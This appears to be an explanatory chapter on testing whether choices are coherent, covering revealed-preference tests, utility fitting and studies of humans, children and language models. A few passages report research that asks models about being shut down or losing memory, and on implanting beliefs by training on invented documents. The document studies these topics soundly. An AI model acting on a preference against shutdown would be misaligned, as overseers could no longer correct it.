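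By a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every chosen basket the best one the entity could afford. Such a function exists if we can find a utility u_t for each basket and a positive number λ_t for each budget, so that for every pair of choices

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

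Here λ_t is roughly what an extra pound is worth to the shopper at choice t. For her two baskets the condition gives

u_corner − u_market ≤ −2λ_market

u_market − u_corner ≤ −2λ_corner.

The corner-shop basket would have to be worth both less and more than the market basket, so no such function exists.

The theorem requires the utility function to be increasing. Without that requirement, a flat function, which represents a shopper who is indifferent to everything, would fit any set of purchases. The tester therefore has to know that the entity wants more of the goods, which is easier to establish for a hungry person than for a language model.

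### From failing to a score

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one violation across dozens of budgets is enough to fail it. Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how severe the failure is. The tester counts a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the entity spent, and looks for the largest e that removes the violations. Each of the shopper's two contradictory preferences was inferred from her spending £10 when she could have bought the other basket for £8, so her CCEI is 0.8. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) interpret the shortfall from 1 as the share of the budget that a person may be wasting, which here is up to 20%.

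The Houtman-Maks index is instead the smallest number of choices that the tester must drop for the rest to satisfy GARP. A money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. A trader could buy each of the shopper's baskets for £8 in the other shop and sell it to her for the £10 she paid, making £4 on the £20 she spent in total.

The indices come apart if we keep the corner-shop basket as it is and change what she buys at the market.

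| Market basket (apples, pears) | Its cost at the corner shop | GARP | CCEI | Money pump | Choices to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg, 2 kg | £8.00 | Fails | 0.80 | 20% | 1 of 2 |
| 3.37 kg, 3.27 kg | £9.90 | Fails | 0.99 | 10.5% | 1 of 2 |
| 3⅓ kg, 3⅓ kg | £10.00 | Fails | 1.00 | 10% | 1 of 2 |
| 3.3 kg, 3.4 kg | £10.10 | Passes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Breaking any one link breaks a cycle, so the CCEI depends on the link that is easiest to break. With 3.37 kilos of apples, the shopper's CCEI is almost perfect, even though she could still have had her corner-shop basket at the market for £2 less. With 3⅓ kilos, her CCEI is perfect even though she still violates GARP. The other two indices register that violation, but they drop to zero when she swaps 33 grams of apples for 67 grams of pears. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index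 can both change smoothly with the choices and give a perfect score only to choices that satisfy GARP.

A tester can nearly always avoid the false perfect score by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, since the chosen baskets then almost never cost exactly the same. She still has to choose an index, though, and her choice may change which of two entities ranks as more coherent.

### How easily a random chooser passes

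The two shops make a weak test because even someone choosing at random would rarely violate GARP. The budget lines cross where the shopper buys 3⅓ kilos of each fruit, and she violates GARP only if she buys more than 3⅓ kilos of the more expensive fruit in both shops. At the market she can buy from 0 to 5 kilos of apples, so a chooser who picks a point uniformly along the budget line buys more than 3⅓ kilos one time in three. The chance is the same for pears at the corner shop, so the chance of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

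Test power, the probability that a random chooser fails, is thus only 11%, so passing is very weak evidence of coherence. The CCEI is no more informative here. Even the most inconsistent pair of baskets scores 0.5, and random choosers average 0.98, because eight in nine score 1 and the rest average 0.83.

A test's power to detect violations depends on how the budgets cross. If prices stay the same while income rises, the budget lines never cross, and no purchases that use up the budgets can violate GARP. Household spending records often make a poor test for this reason. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) note in *GARP for Kids* that market prices usually move too little to reveal violations, especially when researchers group goods into broad categories.

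In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating choosers who pick random allocations along each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. Other researchers draw the simulated choices from those that real participants made, so that they more closely resemble human behavior.

Beatty and Crawford's 2011 measure, predictive success, accounts for the test's power. It is the pass rate minus the share of all possible choices that would pass, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Passing the test with the two shops gives a score of 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11, while passing a test that 99.9% of random choosers fail gives 0.999. Predictive success is a fairer basis for comparison than the pass rate, but it still treats an entity that fails by a penny the same as one that wastes half its income.

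### Adults, children and supermarket shoppers

In the best-known large study of adults, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 budgets to 1,182 adults from a Dutch internet panel. In each round, participants divided points between two accounts at a given exchange rate, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be the one. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 a point. The average CCEI was 0.881. This isn't directly comparable with the higher average of 0.98 for random choosers in the apples and pears example, because 25 crossing budgets give 300 pairs of choices that could conflict, while the fruit example has only one.

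People with more education or income scored higher, as did younger people. Households where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and occupation. This suggests that the score reflects something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

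Harbaugh and his colleagues tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each participant circled a favourite bundle of crisps and fruit juice on each of 11 lists, and took home one of the bundles they had circled. Among the second graders, 26% had no violations, compared with 62% of the sixth graders and 65% of the undergraduates. Only 2% of simulated choosers, who drew at random from the participants' choices, had none. Subtracting that 2% from each group's share gives predictive success of 0.24, 0.60 and 0.63.

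The efficiency index barely changes with age. It was 0.93 for the second graders, 0.96 for the sixth graders (age 11) and 0.94 for the undergraduates. The undergraduates scored slightly lower than the sixth graders even though they had slightly fewer violations. The pass rate, by contrast, rises steeply with age and then levels off.

In the working-paper version, Berry, Harbaugh and Krause (2001) report no correlation between mathematical ability and rational choice. The levelling off in consistency after age 11 may be due to the test, and the researchers warn that a more demanding one might have shown differences between the older groups.

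Dembo and colleagues analyse a test in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 (13%) satisfied GARP. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report an average CCEI of 0.870 for the same people. They also cite a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues as evidence that the index depends heavily on how it is measured, which limits its use as a stable description of how a person decides.

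Data from real shopping give far lower scores. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) used barcode records of what 1,664 Danish households bought each day in 2015. They estimated that the average household wasted around half its day-to-day budget. People who reported stress or worry about money scored higher than others in similar circumstances. Crawford and Pless argue that if the low scores were just an artefact of detailed data, they wouldn't vary with people's feelings in this way.

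They have a point, but it shows only that the estimate contains some signal. A family that buys ice cream in July and soup in December may be following its tastes, but a test over a whole year can count the change as waste. In the terms used earlier, such a family lacks stability but may have one-time consistency. People can therefore look nearly perfect or badly inefficient depending on whether the test covers half an hour of choices between two accounts or a year of supermarket purchases.

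### Language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two commodities at changing rates. Each of four domains used a different pair of commodities: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The model completed 100 runs in each domain, with 25 decisions per run. In a parallel experiment, the researchers gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample, whom they randomly assigned to the standard version or one of two variations.

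In one variation they changed the wording of the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", leaving the budgets themselves the same. In the other they replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options. The average CCEIs were:

| Domain | People, standard | GPT, standard | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
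| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test was strong, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. In the standard version, GPT had no violations in 81 to 95 of its 100 runs, depending on the domain. It scored higher than the human sample in every domain, but by no more than 0.036. Average scores for people in comparable risk experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980, a wider gap than GPT's lead over any human group in this study. The 100 runs all came from one model, so they measure how reliably GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved and are not evidence about language models in general.

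Both variations also lowered people's scores in the risk and time domains, but GPT's scores fell further. Each score compares only choices that GPT made under the same wording. Rewording the prices therefore made GPT's choices less consistent with each other, rather than only shifting them from one set of preferences to another.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks on four models newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo. When each model answered the 25 questions one at a time, the two large ones, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, averaged between 0.994 and 1.000. The two small ones scored somewhat lower. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.953 on the risk task and 0.968 on the social task, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.980 and 0.994.

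The gap between the small and large models widened when Wang and colleagues put all 25 questions in one prompt. Llama fell to 0.841 for risk and 0.756 for social choices, and Qwen to 0.739 and 0.889, while the large models stayed above 0.99. Replacing free answers with a list of options also lowered only the small models' scores. Telling a model to act as someone else, such as an elderly person or a mathematician, did not significantly change the results for any of the four models. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialist roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

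These results fit the idea that larger models choose more consistently, but four models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also both averaged 1.000, the maximum score, in the standard risk task, so the same two-good test could not show whether a more capable model was more consistent. Andrews suggests richer settings, which would be easy to arrange for models because they can answer far more questions than a person would tolerate.

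A harder task produces more failures. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models to rate five statements about moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Over 161 rounds, each model chose from 100 combinations of ratings, with "prices" that limited how the ratings could be combined. The highest rating isn't necessarily the preferred one, so Seror used a version of GARP that doesn't assume more is better. He compared each model's score with scores from random choices among the same options.

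Only seven models beat 95% of the random datasets, and 30 failed to beat 90%. We would expect about two of 39 random choosers to beat 95% by chance. One of the seven was the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model, so this test gives little support to a link between size and consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that revealed-preference results for language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

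### Preferences or spending rules

An entity can get a perfect score without weighing up its options. Someone who spends every budget on apples alone passes, because she always gets the most apples she can afford. Someone who always spends half on each fruit also passes, because she maximises kilos of apples times kilos of pears. At the market she gets 2.5 kilos of apples and 5 of pears, and no other £10 basket gives a product above 12.5. Buying equal weights of both passes too. A company that gives each department a fixed share of its budget could therefore get a perfect CCEI without anyone comparing what the departments do with the money.

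Some people deliberately make choices that satisfy GARP. Harbaugh and his colleagues first tried their test on economics faculty and graduate students, who admitted afterwards that they cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about the crisps and juice. Most chose bundles at the ends of the budget lines because they knew this would produce no violations. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may use simple rules to cope with a complex problem, and that their revealed preferences may then differ from their true ones.

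Chen and his co-authors checked that GPT bought less of a commodity as its relative price rose. This check rules out a chooser who always buys the same good, but someone who splits her spending equally between the goods passes it perfectly, because the same £5 buys fewer pears when pears cost more.

A better check is to keep the numbers and change the goods. If the tester replaces the pears with gravel and the shopper still spends half her money on it, she is following a rule. Comparing GPT's choices across four domains comes close to this check, and they look more like the result of a rule than of tastes. The researchers summarised its choices in each domain with two numbers: a weight on one of the two payoffs or commodities, and a curvature that reflects how readily it swapped one for the other. GPT's weights were all between 0.50 and 0.52, and its curvatures were between 0.46 and 0.52.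 People's curvatures ranged from 0.33 for sharing money with a stranger to 0.98 for choosing between money now and money later.

With both numbers at exactly 0.5, the utility function gives the same choices as the rule of dividing the points in proportion to how many units each point buys. If a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, the rule puts 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. These numbers are averages, so they can't prove that GPT-3.5-Turbo used this rule. But a single arithmetic rule seems a simpler explanation than nearly identical tastes for assets, patience, generosity and meat.

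The rule might also help explain GPT's choices when the prices were in points per unit. Dividing the points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt would mean buying equal amounts of both commodities whatever their prices, and GPT responded much less to prices under that wording. Chen and his co-authors suggest instead that GPT fell back on the midpoint, because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in its training text. But following either rule on every budget would have kept GPT's CCEI at 1, so it must have applied its rule unevenly or switched between rules.

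## Fitting a utility model to choices

Budget tests need prices, and many outcomes researchers ask language models about, such as a carbon tax or an asteroid strike, have none. For these, researchers go back to offering options in pairs and fit a random utility model to the answers. The model assumes that each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and that the entity picks the option with the higher utility at that moment. A person's utilities might vary with mood, while a language model's vary partly because random sampling selects each word.

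Under the earlier formula, the soup taster was equally likely to slip on every pair, whereas in a random utility model she is more likely to slip when she likes the two soups about equally.

### The Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the older model in 1927. Each option's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the utilities of x and y vary independently, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The entity picks x whenever that difference is above zero, so

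P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here Φ(z) is the normal cumulative function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0, 0.84 when z is 1, and 0.98 when z is 2. Suppose leek has a mean of 3, tomato a mean of 2, and both a standard deviation of 1. The means differ by 1, and dividing that by √2 gives a z of 0.71, so the taster picks leek 76% of the time.

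If we doubled every mean and every standard deviation, the formula would give the same choices. We can therefore use the data to estimate how large the gaps between options are relative to the noise, but not the absolute size of either.

Bradley and Terry's model, from 1952, gives each option a single positive number v, its strength:

P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, if leek soup has strength 9, tomato 3 and pea 1, the taster picks leek over tomato 75% of the time, tomato over pea 75%, and leek over pea 90%. A Thurstonian model with equal noise and the same 75% for the first two pairs gives 91% for leek over pea, so a tester would need thousands of tastings to tell the two models apart. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the Thurstonian model can give each option its own variance, so it can describe a soup that the taster enjoys on average but not reliably.

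In both models, the entity usually picks the option with the higher mean or strength, so its majority choices can't form a cycle except by chance in a small sample. Neither model can fit someone who always chooses lottery A over B, B over C and C over A, because any ranking matches at most two of those three choices.

### What held-out accuracy shows

A tester can always fit a utility model to somebody's choices, so she needs a way to tell whether the fit reflects real preferences. Suppose she links 100 drinks in a chain by asking about 99 pairs, the first drink against the second, the second against the third, and so on. No set of answers can form a cycle, so some utility function will match all 99 even if the drinker flipped coins. She therefore fits the model to some pairs and checks its predictions on others she held out. Those predictions will be right about half the time if the drinker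 flipped coins, and nearly always if the drinker has a firm ranking.

High held-out accuracy is good evidence that answers to some questions help predict answers to others, as we would expect from an entity with a single ranking.

But the utilities don't have to represent anything we would call a value. An entity that always picks the option with the longer or more cheerful description also follows a consistent ranking. We also can't tell from a score of 93% whether the remaining 7% is noise or a pattern that no single ranking could produce, and there is evidence that one noisy ranking does not fully explain models' choices.

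The held-out questions also use the same prompt as the others. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested how much this matters by asking eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing all memory between conversations, in five prompt formats. The main analysis excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance between models' preferences depended on the format, and 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases.

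The five formats elicit quite different answers, including a choice between two outcomes, the size of the downside at which the model gives up a reward, and an exchange rate. Some disagreement among them is therefore expected, and the study is small, with five models and 15 outcomes. Still, a utility model with excellent held-out accuracy may predict only answers to the same kind of question.

### The study by Mazeika and colleagues

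The best-known use of the method on language models is by Mazeika and colleagues, who found the low cycle rates described earlier. They wrote 500 outcomes as short texts. Some are small and personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others are large, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They presented these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

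The researchers described two outcomes to the model as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and combined the answers into a probability. These are stated preferences, since the models never received the outcomes they chose, and utilities fitted to them may not predict what a model does when its choices have consequences.

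The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, more than it is practical to ask about. The researchers started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then asked about new pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the model and repeated. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random. That makes sense, because a tester learns almost nothing by asking whether a language model would rather have $10 or an asteroid strike. An optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. A tester who uses it should leave those predictions out of any cycle count, because predictions from a single ranking can't form a cycle.

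Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, also did better on three other measures. They were more decisive, meaning their answers were further from an even split. Their cycle rates were much lower, below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted their held-out choices more accurately. In larger models, the researchers could estimate the utilities nearly as well from the network's internal activity as from its answers.

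Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. But the three scores are not fully independent. If a model's answers move away from 50–50 in line with a single ranking, they will automatically contain fewer cycles and be easier to predict. A small model might also give near-even answers because it doesn't understand the outcomes it is comparing, such as a carbon tax and a rise in interest rates. So at least part of the trend could come from larger models understanding the outcomes better, without their values being any more settled.

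Averaging over the two orders made the utility model fit much better across a wide range of language models. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. The researchers think that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to name a letter. Averaging turns such answers into an even split between the two options.

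This reading is plausible, but a habit of answering "A" only when two options are close in utility would produce the same pattern and the same improvement in fit. Either way, the scores describe choices averaged over both orders of the options, so answers to a question asked once, in one order, are less consistent than the scores suggest.

### Replications in 2026

The finding that model choices fit a utility function has held up with newer models and other options. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 choose between pairs of short descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave. There were 144 descriptions, and Autenrieth asked about all 10,296 pairs instead of sampling adaptively, ten times each, with the order balanced. Cycles appeared in 0.22% of sampled triples, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the choices. With so few cycles, we might expect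 a better match. Ties could explain the gap, because a pair that splits five to five can't complete a cycle, but a utility model may be counted wrong for leaning either way on it.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a larger study by Ren and colleagues, who fitted Thurstonian models to the answers of 56 language models. They showed each language model two conversation transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. Coherence again rose with scale, and the fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of choices. Ren and colleagues treat these utilities as a measure of functional pleasure and pain. Williams objects that a language model could give the same answers by judging which conversation was better, or by playing a character, and a utility model would fit those answers just as well.

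Other results complicate the link with capability. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to choices among 500 items and reported decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first item. Their scale runs from 0, where every pair splits evenly, to 100, where every choice is certain. A score of 65 corresponds to an average split of about 83 to 17. They scored three models as released and again after further training on invented documents, a technique for giving a model a chosen belief or habit.

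| Model | Parameters | Decisiveness as released | After training on invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 65.3 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 84.8 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 67.7 | 56.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is twenty times the size of Qwen3-14B but scores only slightly higher. The extra training halved Qwen's decisiveness, but its average on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell only from 80.7 to 75.1. Two versions of OLMo-3-32B started from the same checkpoint. One scored 61.3, and the other, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 33.2. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because Nutter and colleagues suspect that the chat format distorted one of their other tests on the reasoning version.

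In an informal note, *Your model organisms might be fried*, Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that decisiveness rises with capability within a family of models. It also tends to rise across families, but this pattern doesn't hold among the most capable models. Most of the specially trained models they tested had lost much of their decisiveness. Size probably matters, but what developers do to a model after its initial training can change its decisiveness at least as much.

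Not every study finds coherent preferences. Hung cites Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), who told models to collect as many points as possible and attached a penalty to one of the options. They found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tried, and none in 54.2%. Their models, options and prompts all differed from those of Mazeika and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

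### How option spacing changes the score

Two studies that used the same prompt, number of questions and formula could still get different scores because their options differed. For example, three options might have equally spaced mean utilities and the same noise, with standard deviation s. The chooser draws new utilities for every pair.

If neighbouring options are 2s apart, the chooser picks the better of two neighbours with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 0.921, and the best over the worst with probability Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. It can produce a cycle in two ways:

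- It gets both neighbouring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, with probability 0.921 × 0.921 × 0.002, or about 0.2%.
- It gets both neighbouring pairs wrong and the outer pair right, with probability 0.079 × 0.079 × 0.998, or about 0.6%.

The cycle rate is therefore about 0.8%. If we move the options closer together, so that neighbours are 0.5s apart, the cycle rate rises to about 20%, near the coin-flipper's 25%. The chooser is still as noisy as before and ranks the options in the same order. Every other score in use also changes.

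| | Neighbours 2s apart | Neighbours 0.5s apart |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two neighbours | 92% | 64% |
| Picks the best over the worst | 99.8% | 76% |
| Cycle rate | 0.8% | 20% |
| Repeat agreement | 90% | 57% |
| Decisiveness | 89 | 36 |
| Single choices that the true utilities predict | 95% | 68% |

A cycle rate below 1% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. A chooser must err in fewer than about 1 in 100 choices to achieve it if every pair has the same risk of error, but with well-spaced options it can achieve the same rate while choosing wrongly between neighbouring options 8% of the time.

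Autenrieth's tutoring scenarios are spread out by design, in three equal groups that follow a teaching principle, are neutral about it, or contradict it. A chooser that always preferred the first group to the second and the second to the third, but flipped a coin within each group, could produce cycles only in triples drawn entirely from one group. Those make up about 11% of all triples, and at most a quarter of them would be cycles, so the chooser's cycle rate would be below 3%. That is the right baseline for GPT-5.1, rather than the usual 25%. GPT-5.1's cycle rate was 0.22%, which suggests that it does rank scenarios within groups.

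Suppose a language model ranks a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike with almost no cycles, while a bird choosing among similar food rewards cycles on 20% of triples. The tester can't compare the two scores until the gaps in utility between options are similar for both.

To match it, she can start with a pilot in which each entity chooses repeatedly between many pairs of its own options. She fits a utility model to each entity's choices and picks triples in which neighbouring options split at the same rate for both, say 75 to 25, which corresponds to a spacing of about 0.95s. She will probably have to widen the differences for the bird, perhaps by offering two seeds against five, and narrow them for the model by dropping the asteroid and comparing modest sums of money with modest gifts. Then she collects new choices to compute the score, because some pairs will have split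 75 to 25 in the pilot only by luck. If she can't collect new choices, she can sort her existing triples by their fitted gaps and compare only those with similar gaps.

She should check the model's split separately for each order of the options. GPT-4o's choice between money and a car seems to move from one firm answer to the opposite one, with a stretch in between where it always says "A". If a model always picks the money when it comes first and half the time when it comes second, the average split is 75 to 25, but that split comes partly from position and partly from noise. For some models, she may find no options that can be matched with the bird's.

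Matching also changes what the score measures. At a split of 75 to 25, any subject that follows one ranking with equal noise on every option has a cycle rate of about 11%, however large the noise is, because the tester has spaced the options to suit that noise. If the bird scores 11% and the model scores 18% on a large enough sample, the model has cycles that this kind of noise can't explain. But the comparison no longer shows which of them is noisier. To count noise as incoherence, the tester would have to space the options on an outside scale, such as grams of food or dollars, and no such scale covers both a bird's seeds and a model's asteroid.

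## Using expert ratings and the variance of errors

A researcher can compare a bee with a language model by asking experts which is more coherent, without offering either of them anything. Sohl-Dickstein did this in his 2023 survey. In 2026, he and four colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by measuring how much the models' errors vary from one attempt to the next.

### The 2023 survey

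Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all with a PhD or working towards one, who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. (That makes 15 roles, because one person both listed the organisms and sorted by intelligence.)

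He asked the five to judge how capable each entity is, ignoring how effectively it uses its capability. He asked the other six about coherence in three wordings: how well we can explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and to what degree it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

No rater knew his hypothesis or ranked both qualities, and each started from a differently shuffled list. When he averaged the ranks, the entities one group ranked as more intelligent were those the other group ranked as less coherent. This held separately among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

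Comparisons between those categories are less reliable. Raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures with the same average rank for intelligence. But at least one rater had put every organisation above every individual human because organisations are made of humans, and Sohl-Dickstein suspects that people did not know how to compare such different things. The list of people also covers only part of the range of intelligence, because the volunteer who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid.

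The five raters who ranked intelligence largely agreed, while the six who ranked coherence differed wildly. Random disagreement would only add noise to a relation between averages, but averages can also hide a split among raters. Suppose six raters rank five animals from 1 to 5, with 5 the most coherent. Four rank them in reverse order of intelligence, and two rank them in order of intelligence. The average ranks fall in a straight line from 3.67 for the least intelligent animal to 2.33 for the most intelligent, even though a third of the raters believe the opposite. Such a split would produce wide error bars, and Sohl-Dickstein's were narrower than the effect, so it probably doesn't explain his result. But we can't tell from his error bars how the raters interpreted the question.

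### What the raters may have ranked

The raters may have ranked how well they understood each entity rather than how coherent it was. Sohl-Dickstein himself notes that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of the things crows do. A crow that buries a nut, digs it up and buries it somewhere else may be protecting it from a thief, but a rater who doesn't know about the thief would take this for indecision.

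Even then the ranks would be of some use, since people who supervise a capable system need to know whether experts can tell what it is pursuing. A tester could also ask other raters how well they understand each entity, and compare only those they understand equally well. Sohl-Dickstein would rather replace the ratings. For an animal or a company, he suggests estimating the fraction of a scarce resource, such as food, time or money, spent on activities with no direct link to survival, reproduction or the company's mission. He admits that this also takes judgment, for instance about whether play helps an animal survive.

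The three wordings may also have led the raters to judge different qualities. A commenter makes this point under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user RobertM. The first two wordings suggest an entity with one well-defined aim, while the last is about parts that work against each other. A woman who raises children, plays the cello and runs a shop fits no single aim well, but she needn't be undermining herself the way a man does when he keeps making and dropping the same resolution. If the raters mostly judged the number of aims, they found that cleverer entities want more kinds of things, which is hardly surprising. Sohl-Dickstein proposes giving different raters different definitions to see whether the relation changes.

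Another commenter there thinks the raters were judging something real, and gives the example of Google, which is more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, though its parts are probably less coordinated. The commenter says the pattern is not reassuring, because a weaker species would still be much safer living next to a worm than next to a human.

Among organisations, how the entities were chosen could produce the relation by itself. In a hypothetical set of 400 companies, there are 100 in each combination of clever or dull and coherent or incoherent, so the two qualities are unrelated. The dull, incoherent ones never become famous, so a volunteer listing companies from memory leaves them out. Of the 300 that remain, all 100 dull companies are coherent, but only half of the 200 clever ones are.

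The same could be true of the people and the machine learning models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones. It is less plausible for the organisms, because neuroscientists can have heard of a sea anemone even if it isn't clever or coherent. A more likely problem with the organisms is that raters understand simple creatures better. No single objection applies to all three categories, but together they make the survey fairly weak evidence about coherence itself. Choosing companies at random from a public register would avoid favoring famous ones.

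### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters with repeated attempts at tasks that have a right answer. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors. They split an entity's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the entity's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the sum of the variance over all the questions divided by the sum of the total error over all the questions. It is 0 if the entity makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

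Suppose a postal clerk guesses the weight of a 1 kg parcel many times. At first his guesses average 1.2 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg. After practice they average about 1.07 kg, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 kg.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| After practice | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

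His guesses are now closer to the truth and to each other, but his error-incoherence has risen because his bias shrank faster than his variance. A broken scale that always reads 1.2 kg has an error-incoherence of 0. A clerk who makes no errors has no error-incoherence score, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the openly available Qwen3 family, running each model at least 30 times per question. They used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and a harder science exam called GPQA, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. They also used questions about safety, such as asking the model how it feels about being disconnected. On the two exams, they varied the worked examples before each question, so the variance reflects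 both the change in examples and chance.

The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the higher its error-incoherence. Harder questions increased both bias and variance, but variance grew faster. One commenter under RobertM's post found the rise in incoherence trivial, since harder tasks naturally bring more random mistakes, but only measurement could show which of the two would grow faster.

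Difficulty could still explain the result, because models reason longer on harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence at about the same accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but there is another possible explanation. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that only a long argument can support, in which case longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them.

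Unlike longer reasoning that arose on its own, a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also lowered it, because the average of 32 answers has about 1/32 the variance of a single answer.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

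They found a clearer rise in an artificial task. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that a small network misses the bottom because it lacks the ability to get there, so its bias doesn't show how a system with a different goal would behave. The variance also differs from that in the other tests. The networks always took their most probable next step, so the variance reflects the spread over 4,096 starting points, not over repeated attempts at one problem.

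### How accuracy moves the score

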